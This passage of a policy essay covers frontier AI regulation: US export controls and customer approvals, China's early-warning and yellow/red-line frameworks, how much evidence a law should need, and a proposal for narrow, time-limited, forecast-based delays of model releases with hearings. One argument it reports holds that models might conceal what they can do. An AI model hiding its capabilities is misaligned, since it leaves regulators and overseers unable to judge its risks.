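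The federal government has already restricted models by other means. In June 2026 it used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later that month it approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol one by one. Neither measure was based on a published capability threshold. American developers can therefore face federal restrictions with little warning that are much heavier than their clear, mild duties under state law. A December 2025 executive order challenged state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress.

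### Early warning in China

In April 2025 China's president, Xi Jinping, called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. A later government white paper on national security promised "tiered management" of emerging technologies. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. China's emergency law divides the response to such events into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. The first two phases give officials a reason to prepare before harm occurs.

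China also requires some checks before release. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. A 2025 technical standard covers 31 categories of risk. These rules mainly concern political content, discrimination, individual rights and reliability, so a model could pass even if it were very good at designing a pathogen.

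A non-binding framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model near a yellow line needs more protection and oversight before work continues, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. Developers are supposed to predict a model's capabilities from scaling laws before training it.

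Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to make such policies mandatory and to require tests for catastrophic risks. They place capability thresholds in the prevention phase and repeated testing in the early-warning phase. The proposal would fit existing institutions well, but they cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. Requiring developers to keep a policy would not help much unless they also had to show the results to someone.

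Chinese officials have acted quickly on a warning at least once. In early 2026, after companies and local governments began using an AI agent called OpenClaw, central regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of concerns about data security. The national cyber emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important data. These dangers were modest, and officials were partly controlling their own institutions' software, so the case is weak evidence of whether they would hold back a leading Chinese company's model.

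### How much evidence a law should need

Some people want proof that a kind of model causes harm before the law restricts it. They have a good example in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, where far fewer novices with AI finished the core tasks than forecasters had expected. A legislature that had restricted models because of those forecasts would have acted on a large error. Laws are also slow to change, as the fixed compute line shows. And a company that an official restricts because of a forecast may never be able to prove that the harm would not have happened.

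Supporters of early restrictions reply that waiting for proof guarantees that the law comes late. Older industries improved their safety largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that this may not work for frontier AI because some harms could be irreversible or global, abilities may improve before safeguards exist, models might conceal what they can do, and competition rewards speed.

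Legislative delay makes the problem worse. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until two years later. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months, it grows eightfold over those two years. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold. The trend may not continue, but a legislature that started work only after a disaster would probably be regulating much more capable models than the one that caused it.

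Voluntary commitments might fill the gap, but companies can weaken them. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who feared that Anthropic's move away from fixed thresholds could have a "frog-boiling effect", where danger rises gradually without any single moment that prompts action. They see this as a reason to write such commitments into law.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. A legislature decides whether to give a regulator a power, and the regulator later decides whether to use it. The argument about delay is strong for the first decision, because a regulator without legal authority cannot act quickly even with good evidence. The demand for proof has more force when the regulator is deciding whether to use the power, especially if the restriction is severe. A duty to test models and report the results needs little evidence of harm to justify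 it, because it is a relatively light burden and produces the evidence both sides want.

People who want proof before restrictions are imposed can fairly respond that officials tend to use the powers they have. The limits on a power therefore matter as much as the evidence for creating it.

### Temporary restrictions based on a forecast

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights next week. It has followed its framework, but government testers think there is a 10% chance that the model can break into well-protected systems. California could not stop the release under SB 53. The European Commission could ask the developer to wait, but it could use the interim power to order a delay only if it found an apparent breach.

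A regulator should probably have a narrow power to delay such a release. Under the earlier break-even calculation, a 10% chance justifies even a burdensome restriction when the developer could not withdraw the model later. Recital 112 of the AI Act similarly justifies early notice about open models on the ground that providers may find it harder to take protective measures after release.

A regulator would need more than a general fear of AI to use this power. It should name the model, the dangerous ability, the estimated probability and the test that could change the estimate. It should use the narrowest restriction that addresses the danger and check that the developer can apply it that narrowly. Anthropic apparently could not do so in June 2026.

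The developer also needs a quick hearing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that gives AI providers the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product safety. Under those rules, an authority must state its reasons and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. If the case is too urgent to wait, the authority may act at once, but it must hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. That procedure would suit a restriction based on a forecast, provided someone other than the official who imposed the restriction carried out the review.

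The restriction should expire after perhaps 30 days, with one extension if the regulator produces new evidence. At the earlier rate of 6 units a month, a false alarm would then waste at most about 12 units, compared with 216 if the restriction lasted three years because nobody ended it. When the developer wants to publish weights, the regulator should be able to ask a court for a longer restriction, under a higher standard of evidence.

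Letting regulators restrict a model before it reaches a risk threshold could also make developers' forecasts less honest. EU signatories must tell regulators when they expect to reach the next risk tier. If an early date could lead to a restriction, companies would have a reason to predict a later one. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing how accurate each company's past forecasts were and by never restricting a model solely because its developer predicted it would reach the next tier. They would then need independent forecasts and tests to justify an early restriction.

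A regulator needs staff to act on predicted risk. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also wanted a separate foresight unit, because they had found that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the office. A regulator without such a unit would depend mainly on forecasts from the companies it might have to restrict.
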